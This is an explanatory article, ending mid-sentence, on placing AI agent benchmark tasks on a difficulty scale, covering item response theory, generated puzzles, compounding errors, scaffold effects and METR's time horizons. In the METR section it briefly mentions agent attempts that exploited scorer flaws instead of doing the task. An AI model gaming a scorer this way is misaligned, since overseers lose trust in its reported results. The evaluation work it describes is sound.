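# Calibrating AI agent environments by difficulty to locate capability thresholds

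## Agents, tasks and success curves

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, such as opening files, running commands, reading the output and trying again. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of automatically scored tasks, and usually report only each agent's average pass rate. Calibrating a benchmark by difficulty means placing every task on a scale from easy to hard. The results then show where on the scale an agent starts to fail, as well as how often it fails overall.

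An average success rate doesn't show which tasks an agent can complete. Suppose two agents each complete 50 of 100 tasks. One completes the 50 easiest, while the other completes tasks across the whole difficulty range but fails some very easy ones. Their averages are the same, so the averages don't help someone decide which work to give each agent. The average also depends on the mix of tasks, and adding 100 easy tasks would make both agents appear to improve. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a corpus of 923,158 results from 30 agent benchmarks, cites a finding by Yang and Wang that language models with identical overall accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of individual items.

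Once each task has a difficulty rating, a researcher can draw an agent's success curve, which plots its chance of success against difficulty. The curve should start near 100% for easy tasks and fall towards zero for hard ones. The difficulty at which it crosses a chosen level, usually 50%, is the agent's difficulty threshold.

### What has to stay fixed

Krsteski and colleagues define an agent as a pair of one language model and one scaffold. The scaffold is the software around the model, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists its parts as prompts, tools and control logic. The model only produces text, which the scaffold turns into actions. The scaffold then carries out those actions and feeds the results back to the model.

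The environment is the agent's standard working setting, which consists of the files, database or web pages, the actions the agent can take, the rules, and the scorer. A task is an instruction plus a starting state of the environment. After each attempt, the scorer runs one or more checks, such as a script that executes tests, a comparison with a known answer, or sometimes a second language model acting as judge. A scoring rule then converts the results of these checks into a pass or a fail.

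Part of a task's apparent difficulty comes from how strictly it is scored. HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work in the *Messier* corpus, has 1,000 tasks and 60,187 checks, or about 60 checks per task. An agent passes a task only if it passes every check. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would pass fewer than 5% of the tasks. If the rule required only 90% of the checks, the same agent would pass nearly every task.

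Sometimes an environment measures almost nothing about the agent's ability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined a benchmark in which agents fetch data through a deliberately unreliable interface. The benchmark was meant to test whether agents would retry failed requests, remove duplicate rows, page through to the end and submit the answer, but the scaffold did all of this for them. Agents built on the language models Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer also graded only the form of the submission, not whether the values were correct. Placing these scores on a difficulty scale would not correct either fault.

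To standardize a test, the tester must first decide how to handle the scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), report that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, under one scaffold and 55.4% under another. The scores of the six leading language models under the first scaffold spanned only 4.9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that among comparable models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the language model. A comparison of two scaffolds with one language model is weak evidence for so general a claim, though they cite larger gaps elsewhere, including a fall from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence is enough to establish the narrower point that a score reflects the language model and scaffold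 together.

One remedy is to run every language model in the same scaffold. *Claw-Eval* (2026) does this, with no prompt, wrapper or retry rule specific to any language model. It avoids commercial scaffolds because they change between releases, after which nobody can reproduce the score. Zhang and colleagues point out that any common scaffold suits some language models better than others. Their alternative is to test every combination of language model and scaffold and report how much of the difference in scores comes from each. This is more informative but takes many more runs, since each added scaffold means running every language model again.

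Tools and budgets need the same treatment. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) states its settings for the Doc2Repo benchmark in full: a context window of 256,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), at most 400 steps, and results averaged over three runs. A token cap that doesn't affect one agent could cut another off halfway through a task. *A^2E* (2026) compared scaffolds around a single language model and found that on the benchmark DeepSearchQA their success rates were fairly close, while their token use varied almost tenfold.

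The number of attempts is the easiest condition to overlook. An agent that succeeds half the time and gets three independent attempts at each task has an expected score of 50% if the tester averages the attempts, but 87.5% if the tester counts a single success as a pass.

### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

Item response theory, or IRT, is the branch of statistics that turns a table of passes and failures into abilities and difficulties. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which gives each agent one number, its ability, and each task one number, its difficulty. The chance of success is

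P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The probability of success, P, depends only on the difference between the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, P is 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. An agent of ability 1 has an 88% chance of success on a task of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 12% chance at difficulty 3.

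The two-parameter model adds a slope for each task, which test theorists call its discrimination:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 2, the same agent's chances on the same three difficulties become 98%, 50% and 2%. The threshold stays the same, but the success rate falls more steeply around it. Models of exam results often add a third parameter for the chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer correctly. This parameter is seldom needed in agent testing, because an agent that acts at random almost never repairs a program or finishes a game.

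Plotting the same formula against ability for a fixed task gives the task's own curve. Plotting it against difficulty for a fixed agent gives the agent's success curve, which *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) calls an agent characteristic curve. In the two-parameter model, however, the slopes belong to the tasks, so an agent has different chances of success on a steep task and a flat task of equal difficulty. To draw one smooth curve per agent, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had to assume that slopes were similar across the range.

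Researchers have long disagreed about which model to use. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, prove the property that advocates of the Rasch model value most: under that model, the number of tasks an agent passes carries all the information about its ability, regardless of which tasks they were. If the Rasch model holds and all agents attempted the same tasks, ranking them by pass rate is therefore sound, although the pass rate is not linked to the difficulty of particular tasks. If slopes differ, the ranking is also less reliable, because success on a task with a steep success curve is better evidence of ability than success on one with a flat curve.

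When tasks have different slopes, Rasch's followers discard those that don't fit the model, arguing that they measure something else. Other theorists keep the tasks and estimate their slopes. Truong and Koyejo recommend the simpler model wherever it fits the data adequately. That seems right for agents, because a benchmark may have only a hundred or so tasks, each expensive to build, and a strict follower of Rasch could easily discard half of them.

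### From examinations to game-playing programs

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960 for tests of intelligence and school attainment. The formula had appeared before, but Rasch contributed the requirement that a comparison between two people should not depend on which questions they answered. Frederic Lord, at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, developed the wider theory over the same years, and it now underlies exams such as the SAT and the Graduate Record Examination.

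Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, brought item response theory to language processing. They gave nearly a thousand online workers sets of 90 sentence pairs and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They estimated each pair's difficulty from the answers, then tested a neural network on the pairs that fitted the model. On the easier pairs where the second sentence followed, the network was 96.5% accurate, but its ability came out slightly below the human average because the workers found those pairs easy too. On the harder contradictions it was only 78.9% accurate, yet its ability was at the 96th percentile of the workers.

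Also in 2016, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, replaced human test-takers with 128 classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories. The individual examples were the test items. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo then applied the two-parameter model to programs that act, namely about 40 techniques for playing Atari games and 23 entrants in a 2015 video-game competition.

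### Which tasks are worth running

A task whose outcome is nearly certain teaches the tester almost nothing about an agent. IRT makes this exact through a quantity called information, which measures how sharply one result narrows the estimate of ability. It equals the squared rate at which P changes with ability, divided by P(1 − P), the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. In the two-parameter model that rate is slope × P(1 − P), so the expression reduces to

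information = slope² × P × (1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50%, so a task is most informative for agents whose ability equals its difficulty. A task with a slope of 1 gives 0.25 units of information at that point and about 0.10 when the agent is two units too strong or too weak. Raising the slope to 2 increases the peak to 1.00 but lowers the information at the same distance to 0.07, so steep tasks are more informative than flat ones only near an agent's threshold.

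Information adds up across tasks. Twenty-five tasks of slope 1 placed exactly at an agent's threshold narrow the estimate of its ability as much as about 60 tasks placed two units away. But the threshold is unknown, and it changes with every new agent, so a benchmark that was well placed for last year's agents may provide little information about this year's. A benchmark is saturated when its hardest tasks no longer separate the strongest agents.

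A task's difficulty can't be estimated if every agent passes it or every agent fails it. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo counted a game as solved when a technique at least matched human performance. By that standard, every technique failed seven of the 49 Atari games, including *Ms. Pacman*, and every technique solved *Krull*, so they had to drop all eight. These results could not show whether *Ms. Pacman* was slightly or far beyond the best technique's ability.

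### A scale without a natural zero

The numbers on an IRT scale have no meaning by themselves. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so every predicted chance of success, unchanged. In the two-parameter model, doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero or, when slopes are free, its unit. This means an agent of ability 4 cannot be called twice as able as one of ability 2, and raw numbers from separate fits cannot be compared. Difficulties ran from about −11 to 8 for the Atari games and from about −30 to 85 for the competition games, but this does not show that the competition games were harder.

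Researchers have to choose an anchor for the scale. One convention sets the difficulties to sum to zero, and another sets the test-takers' average ability to zero and its standard deviation to one. Lalor and colleagues used the second convention with a human population, so an ability of 1.2 on their scale means 1.2 standard deviations above the average worker.

This convention is less reliable when applied to AI systems instead of people. Truong and Koyejo observe that the "population" of AI models is whatever researchers chose to test. The tutorial slides *Item Response Theory for NLP* note that an AI system's ability therefore depends on the abilities of the other systems. Suppose five agents have abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Dropping the two weakest and resetting the average to zero moves the agent at 1 to 0, although its behavior has not changed.

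Testers have two main ways to solve this problem. They can hold the difficulties of a common set of tasks fixed and fit each new agent against them. Or they can tie difficulty to something outside the results, such as the time a skilled person needs for the task, which is the basis of the time-horizon measure.

### What the models take for granted

Both models assume that a single ability accounts for an agent's results. Lalor and colleagues found this false even in their small exercise, where recognizing that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither took three separate abilities, each with its own scale. Under either model, two equally able test-takers disagree on a given item with probability 2P(1 − P), which never exceeds 50%. Chance could therefore explain the disagreement on 16% of items that Yang and Wang report at the lower end, but their upper figure of 66%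 is too high for that and implies that the two systems are good at different things.

A single number may still be a decent first summary of ability. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 591 language models in which one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance across benchmarks. That leaves about a third unexplained, and one factor can more easily explain variance across whole benchmarks than across single tasks.

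The second assumption is that, for an agent of a given ability, success on one task is independent of success on another. Agent benchmarks fit this assumption poorly. Several tasks may share a codebase, so an agent that misreads it fails them all. If a scaffold cannot open a certain type of file, the agent fails every task that needs one. The calculation then treats twenty linked failures as twenty separate pieces of evidence, and the estimate looks more precise than it is. Truong and colleagues note a more basic problem, that in long tasks with many steps it can be unclear what should count as one item.

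Another assumption of the models is that more able agents do better on every task. This held for 37 of the 41 remaining Atari games, which had positive slopes. In *Tennis*, one of the exceptions, more able techniques did worse, possibly because a weak player can avoid heavy losses by never serving.

When the assumptions hold, task difficulties do not depend on which agents took the test, and agent abilities do not depend on which tasks they attempted. Truong and colleagues stress that this invariance is an aspiration and that it fails when the statistical model is wrong. The usual remedies are to check the model's fit and to look for tasks that are unusually hard for one family of language models compared with others of equal overall ability.

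### Two meanings of threshold

A difficulty threshold is an estimate of the task difficulty at which an agent succeeds at a given rate. At a 50% success rate, the threshold equals the agent's ability. At any other rate, it also depends on the slope of the success curve. For example, an agent of ability 1 has an 80% threshold of −0.39 if the slope is 1, and 0.31 if the slope is 2. The threshold also depends on the test conditions. If that agent gets three independent attempts at each task and any success counts, its 50% threshold rises from 1 to about 2.35 when the slope is 1.

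A safety threshold is the level of capability at which a developer's policy or a regulator's law requires extra safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on release. Developers and regulators choose this level by considering potential harm. Test results can help show whether an agent has reached the threshold, but they cannot determine where it should be set.

Linking an agent's threshold on the difficulty scale to harm in the world requires an argument about how tasks on the scale relate to that harm, and the customary 50% success rate may be the wrong place to start. An attacker might be able to let an agent try a task a hundred times and tell when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, a 3% chance of success on each gives about a 95% chance of at least one success. With a slope of 1, tasks on which an agent has a 3% chance lie about three and a half units above its 50%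 threshold.

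## Environments whose difficulty can be adjusted

The most direct way to place tasks on a difficulty scale is to create them with a program, called a generator. The researcher increases a setting, such as the size of a maze or the number of useless objects in a room, while keeping the rules the same. If an agent then starts to fail, the change in that setting is the likely cause. Tasks collected from real work rarely allow such a clean comparison, because a harder software repair usually also involves a different codebase and a different kind of bug.

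### How a generator works

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) presents 37 small grid games, each with four levels: easy, medium, hard and expert. In one game, an agent collects colored keys and opens the matching doors to reach a goal. The designer sets the grid size and number of doors for each level. A generator then draws a layout within those limits from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices. Using the same seeds for every agent gives them all identical tasks. Agentick tests each agent on 25 seeds per level of each game, for a total of 3,700 attempts, and reserves other seeds for training.

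A random layout may be unsolvable, for example if a key lies behind the door it opens. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a text-adventure generator that avoids this. The generator first works out which rooms the player can reach, then locks 40% of the doors or containers in a way that keeps the game solvable. It also adds keys and objects that have no use. Berseth supplies a solver program for every game in Agentick, and the solvers' high success rates are evidence that the layouts are solvable.

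Berseth reports success by level for four agents. The first two are GPT-5 mini, a small commercial language model, and Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller open one. The third is the same Qwen model after training on 250,000 example moves from the solvers. The fourth is a set of neural networks that learned from the screen image by trial and error, using the PPO algorithm.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
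|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| PPO networks | 60.6% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.5% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | 64.7% | 46.7% | 36.9% | 30.3% |

Scores in every row fall at each step up in difficulty, which supports the intended order of the levels. The ranking of the agents changes, though: PPO beats GPT-5 mini by 11 points on easy games and trails it by more than 8 on expert ones. This comparison needs care because Berseth trained a separate PPO network for each level of each game, 148 in all. PPO's scores show how hard each level is to learn, while GPT-5 mini's show how one agent performs as tasks get harder.

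The 50% thresholds are known only roughly. For PPO and the trained Qwen model, they lie between easy and medium, and the other two agents are below 50% even on easy. Since nobody has measured the distance between easy and medium, interpolating would be guesswork. The averages also combine very different games. At the hard level, GPT-5 mini and two other low-cost commercial models succeeded in at least 96% of attempts at a game about combining magic scrolls, but failed every attempt at five reasoning games.

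Raising the difficulty level can change several things at once. In a game about flipping switches and retracing one's path, higher levels have more switches, larger rooms and a tighter limit on steps. If success falls, the results don't show which change caused it.

### Puzzles that grow by one setting

A puzzle with a single size setting comes closer to a controlled experiment. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four such puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

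The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying actors and their managers across a river. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with another actor's manager unless the actor's own manager is there too. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. A simulator replayed every answer, and any illegal move failed the attempt.

Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, for example, was 18.2% at eight disks and collapsed at nine. Near the collapse, the models also began writing less working, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token budget left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

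In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiments measured something other than reasoning ability. With a three-seat boat, the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so failures at those sizes are not evidence of a limit in the models. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes in a later version of their paper, but pointed out that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

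Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. By his own estimate, the full solution to a 12-disk puzzle fits in a 64,000-token budget, so the budget can't explain a collapse at eight disks. He suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short, and cites an output containing this explanation. But Shojaee and colleagues report that in the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. A wrong move that early is hard to explain as an attempt to keep the answer short.

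Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about output length. They asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, so output length may have contributed to the original failures but was not the only cause.

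Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution, instead of the solution itself. The models did very well with 15 disks, although he ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence of reasoning. That is a fair point, but the result still matters for calibration, because the form of the answer is part of the task and changing it moved the threshold from about eight disks to somewhere beyond 15.

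The number of pairs turned out to be a poor difficulty setting for the river puzzle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably ferried 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat but struggled with five pairs in a three-seat boat. According to *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), n pairs have 2^(2n+1) possible arrangements before the safety rule excludes some. That makes 2,048 for five pairs and about 3 × 10^60 for 100. The 100-pair puzzle was still easier because the larger boat leaves many more ways to succeed.

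### Giving the model a board to play on

A model that writes out a whole Tower of Hanoi solution has to keep track of every disk without seeing the board. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed that need by connecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulator of the puzzle. At each turn the model saw the current position and its past moves, then made one move through a tool. The simulator blocked illegal moves.

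Success collapsed at fewer disks when the models worked step by step than when they wrote the solution in one go. The models got stuck in loops. At eight disks, about 40% of the time that they returned to an earlier position, they repeated a sequence of moves they had already tried. Su and colleagues suggest that the one-shot format may allow a model to reproduce a memorized solution, which is less useful once the model has strayed from the standard path.

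The evidence is thin because it comes from single runs of two models on one puzzle, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw something similar when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns. The pair began to struggle at four disks, and in most trials moved disks back and forth legally without finishing. All these disk counts describe models from 2025 and are no guide to current ones. A threshold measured on written answers may not hold for an agent that acts step by step.

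### How small errors compound

A sudden collapse looks like the point at which some skill runs out, but it can also come from simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of getting each step right, its errors are independent, and one error ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is p^n, which falls to 50% when

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If every step must succeed and steps fail independently, an agent with 99% reliability per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance on a 693-step task, and at 99.99%, on a 6,931-step task. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the manageable task about ten times as long.

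Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the same arithmetic gives these success rates:

| Disks | Moves | 99% reliable per move | 99.9% reliable per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | nearly zero | 2% |

The agent with 99% accuracy per move solves half the puzzles at six disks but almost none at nine, even though its accuracy hasn't changed and it lacks only reliability. The drop is sharp because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and the agent can fail at any of them. Plotted against the number of moves, the same results form a much gentler curve. The sharpness of a threshold therefore depends partly on which setting the researcher puts on the horizontal axis.

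A constant error rate per move does not fully explain what Shojaee and colleagues saw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. If that means 95% success, it made about 99.8% of its moves correctly, and at that rate it would have an even chance of making about 420 moves without a mistake. But with eight disks its first mistake typically came within about 50 moves, so it must have been less reliable per move on the larger puzzle. It also sometimes made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks than with 10, although the same simple procedure solves both.

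Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how errors compound in a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but when they had to answer without written working, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant reliability of 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but a model that is nearly perfect on its first turn starts well above 95.5%, which suggests that its reliability fell during the task.

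Success fell faster than the formula predicts because accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors this history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models stayed almost perfect, so the length of the history was not their main problem. Mistakes led to more mistakes, which violates the formula's assumption that errors are independent.

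Reasoning models were largely free of this effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their working were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the record of earlier answers was full of errors or correct. Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions leading models could do in a single turn and still get the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, the models would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% reliable per step. The three would score almost the same on a test of single additions, but the longest task GPT-5 could handle was 18 times as long as Gemini's.

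Sinha and colleagues read the Tower of Hanoi collapse as the same kind of failure. They argue that the models knew the plan, since their early moves were correct, but made mistakes carrying it out. This explanation fits Shojaee and colleagues' own finding that giving the models the algorithm didn't help. It is less convincing for the river puzzle, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong by the fourth of 11 moves.

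The arithmetic has two further limits when applied to agents. First, agents can often notice and undo their mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors performs like one with 99.9% reliability, so its threshold rises from 69 steps to 693. Second, tasks can become harder without becoming much longer. In the text adventures of Liu and colleagues, hard games have 16 to 20 rooms and easy ones have three to five, but the average reference solution grows only from 4.2 actions to 5.8. The language model GLM-4.6 still succeeded in 100% of easy games but far fewer hard ones, probably because it had to search a larger house.

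### ARC-AGI-3, a graded set built by hand

Designers can also grade difficulty without a generator by building a series of levels themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. The agent is given no instructions or objective, so it has to work out the rules and how to win by trial and error. At launch in March, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. The human results show that the games can be solved, a check that the original river puzzle lacked.

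The scores then rose quickly, and much of the rise came from the scaffold. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described two changes to the scaffold around its model GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other, called compaction, condensed the record when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two changes.

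OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the Foundation's own tests of the next model showed a similar gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets it carry forward notes of its choosing (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), and 99.9% with OpenAI's scaffold (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). In November 2026 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, again with a specially adapted setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

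Both numbers are correct, but they measure different agents. The standard setup is better for comparing models, while the adapted one gives better evidence of what the model can do with suitable support. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities should probably give the adapted result more weight.

A score of 100% also leaves the adapted agent's threshold unknown, because no game in the set is hard enough to make it fail. To find the threshold, the designers would have to invent and test new games. With a generator, they could produce larger tasks instead, as long as those tasks were harder.

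### What the settings leave uncontrolled

Puzzles of similar size can differ greatly in difficulty. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on two collections of levels for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with the same rules and grids of similar size. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of its attempts at the computer-generated levels but only 4% at levels designed by people. For o3-mini, the figures were 52% and 0%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the human designs, which require planning further ahead and avoiding moves that the player can't undo. A generator that draws layouts at random may seldom produce levels with these demands, so a large grid doesn't guarantee a hard puzzle.

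Generated variants can also differ in unintended ways. For *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had AI coding agents write whole environments from short themes, at an average cost of about four dollars each. Words had their usual meanings in 28 of the 36 environments they kept. In the other eight, the meanings were reversed, so that poison might restore health and water might reduce it. Seven language models averaged 40.7% of the available reward on the reversed environments and 34.9% on the ordinary ones, although the reversed ones should have been harder.

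To find out why, the researchers reversed the wording of ordinary environments without changing the rules. Scores fell by 68.8%, so reversed meanings did make tasks harder. Scores on the original eight reversed environments were probably higher because the coding agents had built them more simply. The first experiment alone would have supported the opposite conclusion. A label such as "reversed" or "expert" is informative only if the generator holds everything else constant, and the safest way to ensure this is to change only one feature of an existing task.

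Berseth describes Agentick's four difficulty ranges as design decisions, and another designer could have put "expert" where "medium" is now. Zhang, Peng and colleagues removed environments that were too easy or too hard to be informative, so their average scores partly reflect that selection.

Even a setting that reliably raises difficulty can only be used to compare tasks within one game. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took about 100 moves, but consistently failed river puzzles that took about ten. The researchers suspect that the training data contained fewer examples of the river puzzle, and they compare sizes only within each puzzle. Eight disks, five pairs of actors and a house with 20 rooms have no common unit, so converting a threshold in one game into a threshold in another requires a measure of difficulty from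 outside the generator.

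## Difficulty measured by human working time

Testers can compare the difficulty of tasks as different as debugging a simulation and solving a sliding puzzle by timing how long a skilled person takes on each. An agent's difficulty threshold on this scale is its time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to 13 language models released since 2019.

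An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread the horizon as the time the agent itself spends working, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### The fastest team in a hacking contest

Cybench, a 2024 benchmark, consists of 40 tasks from "capture the flag" contests, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. It rates each task by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took in the original contest. These times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours. When the benchmark came out, agents working without hints solved no task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. The strongest agents of 2026 solve nearly all of the tasks, so Cybench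 can no longer locate their thresholds.

First solve times are easy to obtain because contest organizers have already recorded them. But the fastest time depends on how many teams entered and how good they were, so the same task would get a lower rating in a bigger contest. A team can also divide the work, which makes its time hard to compare with one person's. METR avoids both problems by paying individuals to attempt each task and averaging their times.

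### Three suites of tasks

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three suites. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. The other 66 tasks are single steps that take a software developer one to 30 seconds. METR wrote them for the study because early models such as GPT-3 fail every task longer than a minute.

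| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script to convert data between formats, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom graphics-processor code |

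A program scores each HCAST task from 0 to 1. Most tasks allow only a 0 or a 1, and METR sets a pass mark for the rest.

Unlike some benchmarks, HCAST does not select tasks because they are hard for current AI systems. Such selection would distort a difficulty scale based on human working time. If a benchmark included only the ten-minute tasks that agents fail, agents would appear worse at ten-minute tasks in general than they are, and their estimated time horizons would be too short.

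METR also requires a task to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### Timing people

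METR's testers are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, they work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It pays bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other testers. The 2025 study drew on more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

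The human time of an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the completion times from its successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one tester takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a logarithmic scale, and a single very slow tester affects it less than the ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four attempts.

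People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Averaging only the successes leaves out people who worked for hours and failed, so it probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to account for failed attempts and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

RE-Bench testers try to get the best score they can, so Kwa and colleagues assigned every task a human time of eight hours. They set the pass mark at the average score of testers who worked for seven to nine hours. If those scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of the experts would fail. An eight-hour RE-Bench task therefore requires an agent to match the average result of a day's expert work, whereas an eight-hour HCAST task is one that successful testers finish in about eight hours.

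For the tasks that take seconds, METR timed its own employees with a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer.

### New hires and experienced employees

The testers know their field but have never seen the project. An employee who maintains a program remembers its past bugs, knows where to look in the code, and can tell whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix. METR designs its tasks to need little of this knowledge so they are fair to people and agents. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours.

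Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix a small set of real issues from METR's own code. By that ratio, a job that takes a contractor five hours would take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than expected from the maintainers' times.

The set was too small to give a reliable conversion factor, but it shows that estimates of "human time" need to specify which humans. Contractors are a sensible choice for comparing agents, which also start without context. But a horizon based on contractor times probably overstates how much of an experienced employee's day an agent could take over.

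### From results to a horizon

METR first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix any faults unrelated to ability. The agent then makes independent attempts at every task in the main suite, within a limit on tokens and time. The 2025 study used about eight attempts per task, and more recent evaluations have used about six. Reviewers check for attempts that exploited a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the task, and rescore them where necessary.

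The success curve that METR fits to the results is

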